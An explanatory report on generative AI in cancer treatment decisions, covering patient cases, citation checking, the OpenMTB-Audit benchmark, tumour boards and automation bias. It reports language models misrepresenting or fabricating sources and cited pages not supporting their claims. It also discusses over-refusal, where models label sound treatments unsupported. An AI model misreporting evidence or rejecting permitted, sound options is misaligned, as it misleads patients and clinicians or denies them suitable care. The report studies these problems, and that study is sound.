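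Brown writes in The ASCO Post's *Using AI to Ensure That All Patients With Cancer Have Access* that he took the suggestion "as a signal to get more expert opinions". He consulted blood specialists at several major cancer centres, including the leader of a planned trial of the combination. That trial had been called off because too few patients could join. He and his oncologists then agreed to try the combination, and he reports a complete response.

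Nobody can tell how Brown would have done on another treatment. He also sells an AI app for cancer patients, and the journal's editors tell readers to regard his column as anecdotal. But his use of the AI is still instructive, because he had already started the standard treatment and put the AI's suggestion to several people who treat his disease before he changed anything. Riley relied on his own reading, and his leukaemia went untreated in the meantime.

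### Why these cases can't give a rate of harm

Suppose 100,000 people with cancer ask an AI about treatment in a year. Its answers might lead 50 to refuse a good treatment and 1,000 to find a better one, or the other way round. In either case, a journalist could easily find cases like Riley's, Granoff's and Brown's. These cases show that both outcomes are possible, but we would need to know how many people asked, and what happened to all of them, to work out how common each outcome is.

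The cases that become public are also unusual. Riley's son already wrote about AI and knew how to contact leukaemia researchers. Granoff and Brown had worked in technology, and Brown had a product to promote. If a less well-connected patient turns down chemotherapy because of a chatbot's answer, the medical record may show only that the patient declined. Cases in which an oncologist quickly talks a patient out of a bad idea are also unlikely to be reported in the news.

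A better study would ask a large group of people about their AI use soon after diagnosis, then follow their treatment and survival. It would still be hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of patients' attitudes, because people who distrust doctors may both consult chatbots more and refuse treatment more. Riley, for example, might have refused treatment even without Perplexity. Randomly offering some patients an AI tool and comparing their later treatment with that of other patients would be more convincing, although many of the other patients would use a chatbot anyway.

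Counting good and bad answers isn't enough to show whether an AI tool does more good than harm, because the consequences of those answers differ so much. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which Kollayan and Cebeci gave Gemini and Grok 20 descriptions of possible mouth cancer every day for a week. Gemini gave the right advice about seeing a professional 90.0% of the time and Grok 92.1%, but Gemini failed to recommend a visit in two high-risk scenarios. The review argues that many correct answers can't offset a few failures like these. That is true for the patient who gets the wrong answer, but to judge the tool's overall effect we would also have to count the people with early cancers who saw a doctor sooner because of it.

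### Trust and disclosure

Most of the available surveys measure attitudes to AI rather than how often patients tell their oncologist about AI advice or change treatment because of it. Khusainov (2026), in the Russian publication Medical Insider, describes a review of research on what people affected by cancer think of generative AI. The reviewers searched up to July 2026 and found only 32 suitable studies, covering 4,919 patients, survivors and carers.

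In the Munich survey by Moser and colleagues, 65.8% of radiotherapy patients expected to keep trusting physicians more than language models, even as the models improve. Only 16.5% were convinced that the models provide all the information needed for a shared decision about treatment. Among the professionals surveyed, 77% believed that patients would rely on language models in the future, compared with 29.1% of the patients. Few of the patients had used a language model at the time of the survey, so their views could change with experience.

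*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026, Pew Research Center) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Riley would probably have agreed, at least until the last months of his life, so satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was right.

References in a chatbot's answer may make people less likely to check with a doctor. In *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors’ Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools*, a small interview study, all participants preferred to get medical advice about their cancer from a professional, but they said they would be less likely to follow up with one if a chatbot backed its answer with evidence-based sources. Developers add references partly so that users can check the answers, and Riley's experience suggests that this can give a patient false confidence.

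In another interview study, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, participants used chatbots more safely, to understand medical terms and prepare for appointments, and compared the answers with what their doctors told them. All of them came from one hospital, so they may not be typical.

Outside cancer, Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* describes a Rock Health consumer survey in which 40% of users consulted a provider after asking a chatbot about health. Some users adjusted their medication, but the survey doesn't show whether they asked a doctor first or whether the change was a mistake.

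Patients also get bad advice from sources other than chatbots. Physicians surveyed for TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) blamed social media for misinformation more than they blamed patients' use of AI. But they may underestimate AI's role, because a patient who repeats a chatbot's claim won't always say where it came from.

The study of newly diagnosed patients recommends that doctors make it easy to discuss AI use without judgement. Riley's case shows why, since his son Ben's angry phone call only made him more determined. But openness isn't always enough. Riley put off the treatment even though he had sent his report to Marzbani, whom he liked and respected.

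## Checking sources and auditing recommendations by software

Joe Riley checked Perplexity's citations by hand and still trusted a report that misrepresented the sources it cited. Software can check citations much faster, and some programs also judge whether the recommended drug suits the patient. These programs catch many mistakes, but one that reports no problems may have checked only whether the links work.

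### Four questions about a citation

Before anyone relies on a reference in a treatment proposal, a person or a program should answer four questions, in this order:

1. Does the document exist?
2. Is it current, and has the journal retracted it?
3. Does it say what the answer claims?
4. Does it apply to this patient?

In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) similarly distinguish between existence, support and suitability. They warn that a list of references often shows only whether the sources exist, and sometimes doesn't show even that.

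A fabricated reference cites a document that doesn't exist. Software can catch most of these by looking up each reference in PubMed or a trial registry. A citation error is harder to catch because the document is real but doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about mRNA vaccines by reporting an efficacy of about 91% and citing a PubMed number. The link worked, but it led to a paper about eye disease that never mentions a vaccine. Because the efficacy figure was roughly right and the model had named the correct trial, only someone who opened the paper would have noticed the error.

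Software that looks up references can mistake real papers for fabricated ones. Jeong's program at first recorded a paper as missing whenever the database was overloaded and did not respond, which inflated its count of fabricated references more than tenfold.

A program can check for retractions fairly easily by looking for PubMed's retraction label. Outdated papers are harder to detect. To catch a proposal based on the old sacituzumab govitecan study, a program would have to compare the proposal with the current guideline as well as the paper.

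Whether the evidence applies to the patient depends on facts that aren't in the cited paper. A citation checker could therefore approve a citation of the melanoma trial of vemurafenib in a proposal to give the drug to someone with colon cancer.

### How often citations fail

Fabricated references used to be very common. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* describes an early test of a chat tool that used GPT-4. Librarians could confirm the existence of only 60 of its 162 references (37%). Jeong tested three newer models that could search PubMed and nine other biomedical databases, and only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations didn't exist.

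The exception was GLM-5.1, which invented about 15% of its relatively few citations. Most of the invented citations were clinical trial registration numbers written from memory. A patient with few options left may be looking for this kind of information.

Long reports may also be riskier than short answers. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, an OpenAI model with web search drafted an update to a German lymphoma guideline in August 2025. The draft included 12 invented studies and 15 data errors, such as attributing one trial's results to another. The model reported 11 of 13 trial results correctly in the first half of the draft but only 5 of 13 in the second. When the researchers asked it about one trial at a time, it was 99.2% accurate.

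Citation errors are now much more common than fabricated references. Jeong had a model read the title and abstract of each real paper and judge whether it supported the claim it was cited for. 15.9% of the citations didn't support their claims at all, and 37.4% supported them fully. With a second model, the unsupported share was 10.6%. In a small sample, people without expert training flagged fewer citations, so even the lower figure may be too high.

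In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test of a product that patients use. In September, they put 3,611 health questions to Google and examined its AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above the search results. About a fifth of the statements were factual claims with no citation. A checking program found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. The program was stricter than human checkers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). In one answer, Google advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages included this advice.

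The Overviews also cited no sources for 17.6% of the high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones. This may be partly because Overviews without citations tended to answer longer questions.

When another model scored Google's AI Overviews against criteria written by doctors, those with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may write much of the answer from what it learned in training and find matching links afterwards, though they couldn't test this. A citation check can still find claims that lack evidence, but passing one is weak evidence that the advice is right.

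Asking a model for exact quotes makes its claims easier to check, because a program can compare each quote with the source word for word. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked them to support every claim with a quote. GPT-5.4 provided a genuine quote for 98.3% of its claims, and the quotes fully supported 75.6% of them. Claude Opus 5 provided genuine quotes for 98.0% but full support for only 37.1%. A quote might confirm that a drug suits people with a certain condition but leave out the dose given in the claim.

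Most of those claims weren't wrong. When the researchers searched the same parts of the guidelines for better quotes, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A checker that rejected every claim with an incomplete quote would have rejected many claims that the guidelines supported.

### Limiting a chatbot to vetted sources

Developers can also limit a chatbot to sources that experts have checked. Medical professionals write and review the pages of Cancer Information Service, a public website run by the National Cancer Center of Japan. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) compared chatbots that answered only from this site with chatbots that used the top Google results and chatbots that had no reference material.

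The researchers asked 62 questions in Japanese. The website covered half of them, and the other half came from a public question-and-answer forum. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it included invented names, incorrect information or claims without evidence.

| Source and model | Covered questions answered (of 31) | Hallucinations | Other questions answered (of 31) | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
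| Vetted site, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Vetted site, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| No sources, GPT-4 | 31 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| No sources, GPT-3.5 | 31 | 15 | 31 | 10 |

Across all 62 questions, the hallucination rate for GPT-4 was 0% with the vetted site, 13% with Google and 37% with no sources. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 3%, 23% and 40%.

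These rates count an unanswered question as a success, which makes Google look more helpful than it was. On topics the vetted site didn't cover, GPT-4 hallucinated in 6 of the 16 answers it gave with Google (38%) and 11 of the 31 it gave with no sources (35%). Google seems to have reduced GPT-4's errors on these topics mainly by making it answer less often. The vetted site did better, with no hallucinations in the 22 answers GPT-4 drew from it.

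However, the vetted chatbots left many questions unanswered. They answered no questions that the website didn't cover, and GPT-4 also failed to answer nine that it did. The researchers think the search may have missed the relevant pages. Some refusals were more useful than others. When asked which hospital in part of Sapporo treats bile duct cancer, one vetted chatbot said it didn't know but suggested contacting a cancer support centre. The chatbots without sources listed hospitals, including one that doesn't exist.

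Both models are long out of date, and most of the questions were simpler than a request for a treatment proposal, but newer models would face the same trade-off. A patient who has run out of standard treatments may want to know about a trial that opened last month, which a general information site is unlikely to cover. If a vetted chatbot can't help, the patient may ask another chatbot.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

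A program can also check the content of an answer after a model has written it. The program splits the answer into small claims, searches a guideline for passages about each one, and uses a model to judge whether the passages support the claim. It then rewrites any unsupported claims.

If an answer recommended datopotamab deruxtecan as "a preferred second-line treatment for EGFR-mutated lung cancer, whatever the first treatment was", the program would check the claim about the mutation separately from the claim about the first treatment. The claim about the mutation matches the NCCN's guideline, but the guideline lists the drug as a preferred second-line treatment only after osimertinib plus chemotherapy, so the program would add that condition.

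In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) tested this method with guidelines on breast and prostate cancer. Their hardest test used GPT-4o on 40 real tumour board cases. The program caught 46% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. It improved half of the answers and made 7.5% of them worse.

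In the tumour board cases, the program detected only a quarter of the hallucinations, though there were very few. The 80% detection rate in the paper's abstract comes from a different model and simpler questions about prostate cancer.

Checking every claim used about ten times as much text processing as writing the answer, and it wasn't always better than having models criticise and revise their own answers. Vladika and colleagues scored both methods on a general medical test. Self-criticism helped GPT-4o more than claim-by-claim checking did, and neither method made a clear difference for three newer Gemini models. Claim-by-claim checking clearly did better for two small models. It also links each claim to a guideline passage that a doctor can read.

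*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) is the most detailed study of how this kind of checking fails, though it covers heart disease rather than cancer. In November, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split the answers into claims and checked them against European guidelines. The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, giving 1,920 checked answers.

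One run of the program caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the true errors, depending on the search method, while three runs combined caught between 71% and 80%. Checking an answer costs less than two cents, so running the program three times is affordable.

These percentages are rough because they come from 59 errors that at least one run flagged. Errors that every run missed aren't included, so the true catch rates are probably lower. But each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, so some of the errors a run "missed" may not have been in its answer.

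Only 284 of the 606 flagged claims (47%) were true errors. Another 235 agreed with the guideline, and the checking model had flagged them by mistake. Thirty-seven matched a different edition of the guideline, which shows how easily a checker can confuse outdated claims with invented ones. The remaining 50 were correct according to other sources.

False alarms can do harm because the program rewrites whatever it flags. After correction, 49 of the flagged claims that remained in the answers were true errors, and the correction step had introduced 17 of them. A patient who saw only the corrected answer could not know that an earlier version had been right.

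Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of the final answers contained a true error, but this figure excludes errors the program never flagged. A doctor reviewed 100 claims the program had accepted, and from this sample the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That would be about 450 wrong claims, or roughly one for every four answers. The errors the doctor found were fairly small, such as a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

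A second model helped to locate these errors. GPT-5.4 disagreed with 11 of the accepted claims that the doctor reviewed. Three of those 11 were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. Disagreement between models could therefore help a doctor decide what to check first.

Checking an answer claim by claim can't find what the answer leaves out, because a missing treatment produces no claim to check. This is one reason a fact-checking agent isn't enough. One had already reviewed the breast cancer answers from Brazil, which still lacked 12 important recommendations. Breaking an answer into separate claims can also hide a bad argument, since every claim may be true even if the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

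The guideline may also contain errors. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, two models checked 28 German cancer guidelines from 2025 for mistakes. They found an error in the formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia, that could have made a high-risk patient look low-risk. Running the models cost less than 50 cents per guideline, and a person needed 10 to 15 minutes to check what they had flagged. The models found mistakes that the experts had overlooked, but nobody reread all the guidelines to see what the models had missed.

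### OpenMTB-Audit and treatments that need review

None of these checks directly tests whether a drug suits a particular patient. Ashrafi and colleagues built OpenMTB-Audit, released in October 2026, to measure how well software can judge that. It has 500 invented lung cancer cases, each with a short patient description and a proposed drug. The software must give each proposal one of four labels.

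| Type of case | Number | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendation | 200 | Supported |
| Drug doesn't match the mutation | 60 | Unsupported |
| Evidence comes from a different cancer | 60 | Unsupported |
| Uncertain or irrelevant variant treated as a target | 60 | Unsupported |
| Important information missing | 60 | Insufficient information |
| Suitable drug, but important cautions left out | 60 | Partially supported |

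"Partially supported" means that there is good evidence for the drug, but an oncologist should review the case before the patient takes it. For example, suppose osimertinib is proposed for a woman with EGFR-mutated lung cancer who spends most of the day in bed. The drug matches her mutation, but she may be too frail for it. Labelling it "supported" would hide that risk, while labelling it "unsupported" could deprive her of a treatment that might help.

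The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with four prompts each. Some prompts included a list of steps to follow or evidence from a database, and all explained what "partially supported" meant. Even so, the models almost never used this label correctly. The best of the eight combinations of model and prompt got 10 of the 60 cases right, and the other seven got none or one.

Ashrafi and colleagues call this over-refusal and report rates between 83.3% and 100%. Over-refusal usually means that a model rejects a harmless request because it is too cautious, but their figures also include the opposite mistake, wrongly labelling a treatment "supported". In one set-up with a 100% rate, GPT-4o labelled 29 of the treatments "unsupported" and 31 "supported". A wrong "supported" label is probably more dangerous for a frail patient whose family is looking for permission to go ahead.

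The models were much better at catching plainly bad proposals than at noticing missing information. No set-up labelled more than 2.2% of the unsupported treatments as supported, while the best set-up chose the right label for 58% of the cases with missing information.

The benchmark's overall safety score does not reflect much of this. One set-up scored 90.9 out of 100 but labelled only 55.4% of the cases correctly. Most of the points are awarded for not calling a doubtful treatment "supported", so a program that labelled all 500 cases "unsupported" would score at least 80, despite rejecting 200 sound recommendations.

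Ashrafi and colleagues also built an auditor that uses fixed rules instead of a language model. It extracts facts such as the stage, mutation and performance status from the description, then looks for FDA approvals and published evidence that match the drug to the mutation and the cancer. If an important fact is missing, it returns "insufficient information". If the evidence supports the drug but the patient is very frail, it returns "partially supported" and refers the case to an oncologist. It then writes a report explaining the result.

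The auditor labelled 91.2% of the cases correctly, including 56 of the 60 "partially supported" ones, and it never approved an unsupported treatment. Because it follows fixed rules, it gives the same result every time, and a doctor can see which rule led to each decision.

But the test strongly favoured the auditor. It used the same evidence that the researchers had used to write the cases, and its rules closely followed the definitions of the labels. When the researchers removed five groups of mutations from its evidence, its accuracy on the 165 affected cases fell to 47.9%. It still caught all the unsafe proposals in those cases, but it labelled sound ones "insufficient information". A patient with a rare mutation could easily get the same unhelpful answer.

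The comparison with language models is also out of date, because the researchers used 2024 versions of both models for tests they ran in June and July 2026. A current model might use the "partially supported" label much more reliably, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

Two oncologists labelled 50 of the cases without seeing the official answers. One gave the official label in all 50, and the other in 34. They mostly disagreed about whether a proposal included enough information and whether an acceptable drug was the best choice. The second oncologist used "insufficient information" for only one of the 10 cases that officially had that label, often because the genetic evidence seemed sufficient without the patient's performance status or earlier treatments. Using a fixed rule to apply one oncologist's standard can make the labels consistent, but it can't show which oncologist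 is right.

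## Review by clinicians and tumour boards

The rule-based auditor in OpenMTB-Audit can only report that a fact is missing. An oncologist can find it by opening the full record, phoning another hospital or examining the patient. That is a good reason to have a clinician review a model's proposal before anyone acts on it. But doctors accept wrong advice from models too, sometimes after reaching the right answer on their own.

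### What a clinician adds

The family of the 76-year-old man with stomach cancer might tell a chatbot that he "gets tired easily". An oncologist who sees him struggle to get out of his chair would probably record a performance status of 3. An examination could also reveal fluid in his abdomen, or numbness in his feet from earlier chemotherapy that another drug would make worse. A model can't take these findings into account unless someone writes them down.

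Scan and pathology reports leave things out too. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, point out that a written report may lack the detail a surgeon needs to plan an operation. A radiologist can go back to the images to check how close a tumour is to an artery, and a pathologist can check whether a biopsy contained enough cancer cells for a negative genetic test to be reliable.

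The clinician also has to find out what the patient wants. He might accept severe side effects for a chance of a few more months of life, or refuse any drug that requires weekly hospital visits. If he wants the treatment, someone has to check whether the hospital can supply it and who will pay. Someone also has to order blood tests, decide when to scan him and tell him whom to call if he gets a fever at night.

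The doctor who signs the prescription has to explain it and answer for it. In *How AI Could Help Doctors Across the Cancer Care Team*, City of Hope oncologist Markman (2026) calls letting AI make the decision "cognitive surrender" and says of it, "No. Never." He does want models to remind doctors of things they have forgotten, such as a patient's heart attack a year earlier. Gallagher (2026) reports in *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* that a panel of oncology leaders took much the same position in November.

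Doctors need time to review a proposed treatment properly. If an oncologist approves it between two appointments, without opening the scans or asking what the patient wants, the review adds little beyond formal approval.

### How a tumour board handles a case

The treating doctor usually starts the review by registering the patient and writing a question for the board. At the university hospital in Mainz, Germany, the registration for head and neck cancers includes the diagnosis, stage, imaging and pathology reports, earlier treatments and other illnesses (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*). Surgeons, a medical oncologist, a radiation oncologist, a radiologist and a pathologist then discuss the case and agree on a recommendation.

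On most boards the radiologist shows the scans and the pathologist describes the tumour before the others suggest treatments. The patient rarely attends, and a busy board may have only a few minutes per case. Afterwards the treating doctor discusses the recommendation with the patient, who can turn it down.

The effect of tumour board meetings on survival is uncertain. *Effects of multidisciplinary team working on breast cancer survival* (Kesson and colleagues, 2012) covers 13,722 women in the west of Scotland. Before hospitals in one area introduced specialist teams, deaths from breast cancer there were 11% higher than in neighbouring areas, and afterwards they were 18% lower. The hospitals had reorganised much of their breast cancer care at the same time, so the teams' meetings may not explain all of the improvement. *Tumor Boards and the Quality of Cancer Care* (Keating and colleagues,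 2013) compares 138 medical centres for US veterans. After adjustment for the number of comparisons, having a tumour board was associated with only one of 27 measures of care.

### Where a model could enter

A model could prepare the case for the tumour board, which seems to be what models do best, since they can gather scattered facts from hundreds of pages of notes. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, clinicians gave models' case summaries average ratings of 3.57 to 4.59 out of 5, depending on the hospital, but gave the models' treatment recommendations only 2.0 to 3.6. A summary could still omit something important, such as earlier radiotherapy to the neck, and the board may then discuss the patient without knowing about it.

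The board could also see a list of treatment options before its discussion. HemaGuide, the system for blood cancers, typically produces a recommendation in 39 seconds, while preparing a case for a molecular tumour board by hand usually takes hours, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026). The list could include a trial that nobody on the board knows about. It could also narrow the discussion to the drugs it names, especially if the meeting is running late.

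A model may be safest when used after the board has decided, as a check on the decision. Buhr and colleagues tried this with 17 patients in Mainz, in one of the few studies where a model's advice could change the care of real cancer patients. They gave the registration details to two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, running on an ordinary laptop so that no data left the hospital. The board discussed each case as usual, without knowing in advance which cases the models had processed, and saw the models' recommendations only after reaching its own. The ethics committee required this order and allowed a change to the board's recommendation only if a model's output pointed to something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

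The board changed one of its 17 recommendations (6%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 29%). It added a follow-up examination after gemma-3-12b flagged a CT finding, unrelated to the main tumour, that nobody had followed up. The report doesn't give the result of that examination, so we don't know whether the patient benefited.

The models' own plans were much less useful. Each model's first-choice treatment matched the board's in fewer than half of the cases. Board members marked gemma-3-12b's advice as potentially hazardous in 25 of 93 ratings (27%) and gpt-oss-20b's in 14 of 83 (17%). Several members rated each answer, so these percentages aren't shares of patients. One model mistook an examination to collect tissue samples for an operation that had left some of the tumour behind. Leading models would probably make fewer errors like this, but hospitals often can't send patient records to them.

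### What 31 tumour board studies found

Konzmann and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of LLMs in tumour boards, published between January 2023 and November 2025 and covering 3,845 patient cases. Breast cancer was the most common subject, with 11 studies. The LLMs' agreement with the board ranged from 16% to 94% in breast cancer. It reached 93% in a study of prostate cancer, but was 38% for second-line treatment of head and neck cancer and 12.9% for invasive procedures in kidney cancer.

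The reviewers describe a "complexity gap", in which models do well on routine cases that follow a guideline and worse on rare or complicated ones. That pattern seems plausible, but comparing the studies can't prove it because they used different models, prompts and definitions of agreement. If it is real, it limits how much a board would gain from these models, because difficult cases most need discussion. In brain tumours, a model tended to recommend treatment in borderline cases where experts might have chosen to wait.

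Disagreements often arose because the board had information the model lacked, such as how frail the patient was or what the hospital could offer. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* followed 100 patients and found that ChatGPT's recommendations matched the board's 76.4% of the time, and that most mismatches involved individual factors like these.

Twenty-nine of the 31 studies were retrospective, meaning that researchers compared a model's answer with a decision the board had already made. The review concludes that all the evidence is retrospective, but it describes one study, *The imitation game* (Li, Kalisa and colleagues, 2025), as a prospective validation involving 21 sarcoma centres. The review also includes a brain tumour study that appears to be *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, which collected its 101 cases prospectively.

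A prospective study can still leave the model out of treatment decisions. In the brain tumour study, the researchers only compared ChatGPT's advice with the board's. A team in Hyderabad, India, did the same with 106 patients and found moderate to high agreement, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*. HemaGuide's month-long test in 64 patients also kept the model's advice out of decisions. These studies avoid some of the problems of looking back at old cases, but they can't show what doctors do with a model's advice once they see it.

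Only eight of the 31 studies hid from raters whether a recommendation came from the model or the board, and only four separated serious disagreements from minor ones. None measured costs or time saved. Konzmann and colleagues want trials that test whether a model improves doctors' decisions, but none of the studies described here randomly assigned cancer patients to doctors with or without a model's advice.

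### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement or other evidence supports a different conclusion. It is the main reason to doubt that a doctor's review makes a proposal safe.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions as well as ordinary sources. Half the doctors had access to the model's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

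Doctors given normal suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the doctors given the flawed set scored an average of about 28 points lower on the other three. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT without being told to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

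Because the trial had no group working without AI, it can't show how much of the gap came from bad advice misleading doctors and how much from good advice helping the others. It also tested diagnosis, where a doctor can compare a suggestion with the symptoms on the page. Checking a treatment proposal may mean reading several trials, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check.

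References can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each question, they saw a model's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

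The table shows what they did when they and the model disagreed.

| Situation | A citation seemed to support the model | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors were very good at rejecting a wrong answer when its citations looked irrelevant. When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. That is a small sample, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked convincing, so the questions in the two groups may have differed. Still, the result fits Joe Riley's experience, and these doctors were working in their own field.

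Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The experiment didn't involve a language model, but a doctor who has seen a chatbot give good answers for months may also trust a wrong one.

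Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received a model's assessment before seeing the patient. When the researchers tried to tell these specialists' notes from those of specialists who hadn't received an assessment, they did little better than guessing. The specialists evidently weren't copying the assessments wholesale. But the researchers didn't insert errors into the assessments, so the trial can't show whether the specialists would have caught a wrong one.

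### How many errors get through

The numbers in this example are invented. A model writes 100 treatment proposals, and 20 of them contain a serious error. Reviewers reject every proposal in which they notice an error and approve the rest.

| Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Approved proposals with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 4 of 84 (5%) |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 8 of 88 (9%) |
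| 40% | 8 | 12 | 12 of 92 (13%) |
| 20% | 4 | 16 | 16 of 96 (17%) |

Even with careful reviewers, four patients could receive a seriously wrong treatment that a doctor has approved. The approval may make the error harder to find, because a pharmacist or relative will assume someone has checked the plan.

We don't know how often reviewers would catch errors in cancer proposals. In the skin disease experiment, doctors who had already chosen the right answer kept it 65% of the time when the model was wrong. At that rate, seven of the 20 errors would remain. If every error came with a convincing citation, the rate would be 35% and 13 errors would remain. Both rates could be too high, since a reviewer who doesn't already know the right treatment is less likely to notice a wrong one.

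A more accurate model may not reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers, because they may read less carefully after seeing dozens of good proposals in a row. If a model makes 20 serious errors in 100 proposals and reviewers catch 16, four remain. If a new version makes only five but reviewers catch just one, four still remain. The better model is still worth having, because only one error would remain if reviewers kept catching 80% of them.

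Adding a second reviewer helps most when the two work independently. If each catches 80% of errors, and missing an error is no more likely for one when the other has missed it, fewer than one error in 20 will remain on average. But if both rely on a case summary that omits the patient's heart attack, they will both miss that a proposed drug is dangerous for that patient. A tumour board can have the same problem if all its members rely on that summary, however many specialists attend.

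Reviewers can also reject good advice. If they turned down 10% of the 80 sound proposals, eight patients could miss a suitable treatment. Four remaining errors might still be an improvement if the same doctors would have made eight serious errors without the model. A fair test has to compare review with ordinary care as well as with a perfect reviewer.

### Does the doctor improve on the model?

Several trials have failed to find that a doctor and a model together do better than the model alone, as the usual argument for review assumes. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see a customised GPT-4's analysis of written diagnostic cases either before or after forming their own view. Doctors who saw it first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which wasn't significantly different.

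An earlier trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, is closer to treatment decisions. It randomly assigned 92 doctors to manage five cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Current models are much stronger, so a doctor who sees only the same text as the model may now add even less.

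However, these trials leave out most of what a clinician contributes. Everyone received the same written facts, and nobody had to examine a patient, reopen a scan or find out that a drug was unaffordable. The trials are good evidence against asking doctors to second-guess a model from a summary, but much weaker evidence about review by an oncologist who knows the patient and looks for what the summary left out.

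### Designing the review

The most common suggestion is that doctors write down their own judgement before seeing the model's output, so that they have to notice when they change their minds. This may also stop the model's first answer from shaping the rest of the review.

Everett and colleagues found similar overall scores whether doctors saw GPT-4's answer before or after working out their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). But GPT-4 was usually right in these cases, so doctors could score well by following it. To find out which order is safer, researchers would have to compare them on cases where the model is wrong.

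Recording a judgement first doesn't prevent automation bias either, since the doctors in the skin disease experiment recorded theirs and still abandoned correct answers. In the second-opinion group of Everett and colleagues' trial, seeing GPT-4's analysis raised doctors' scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

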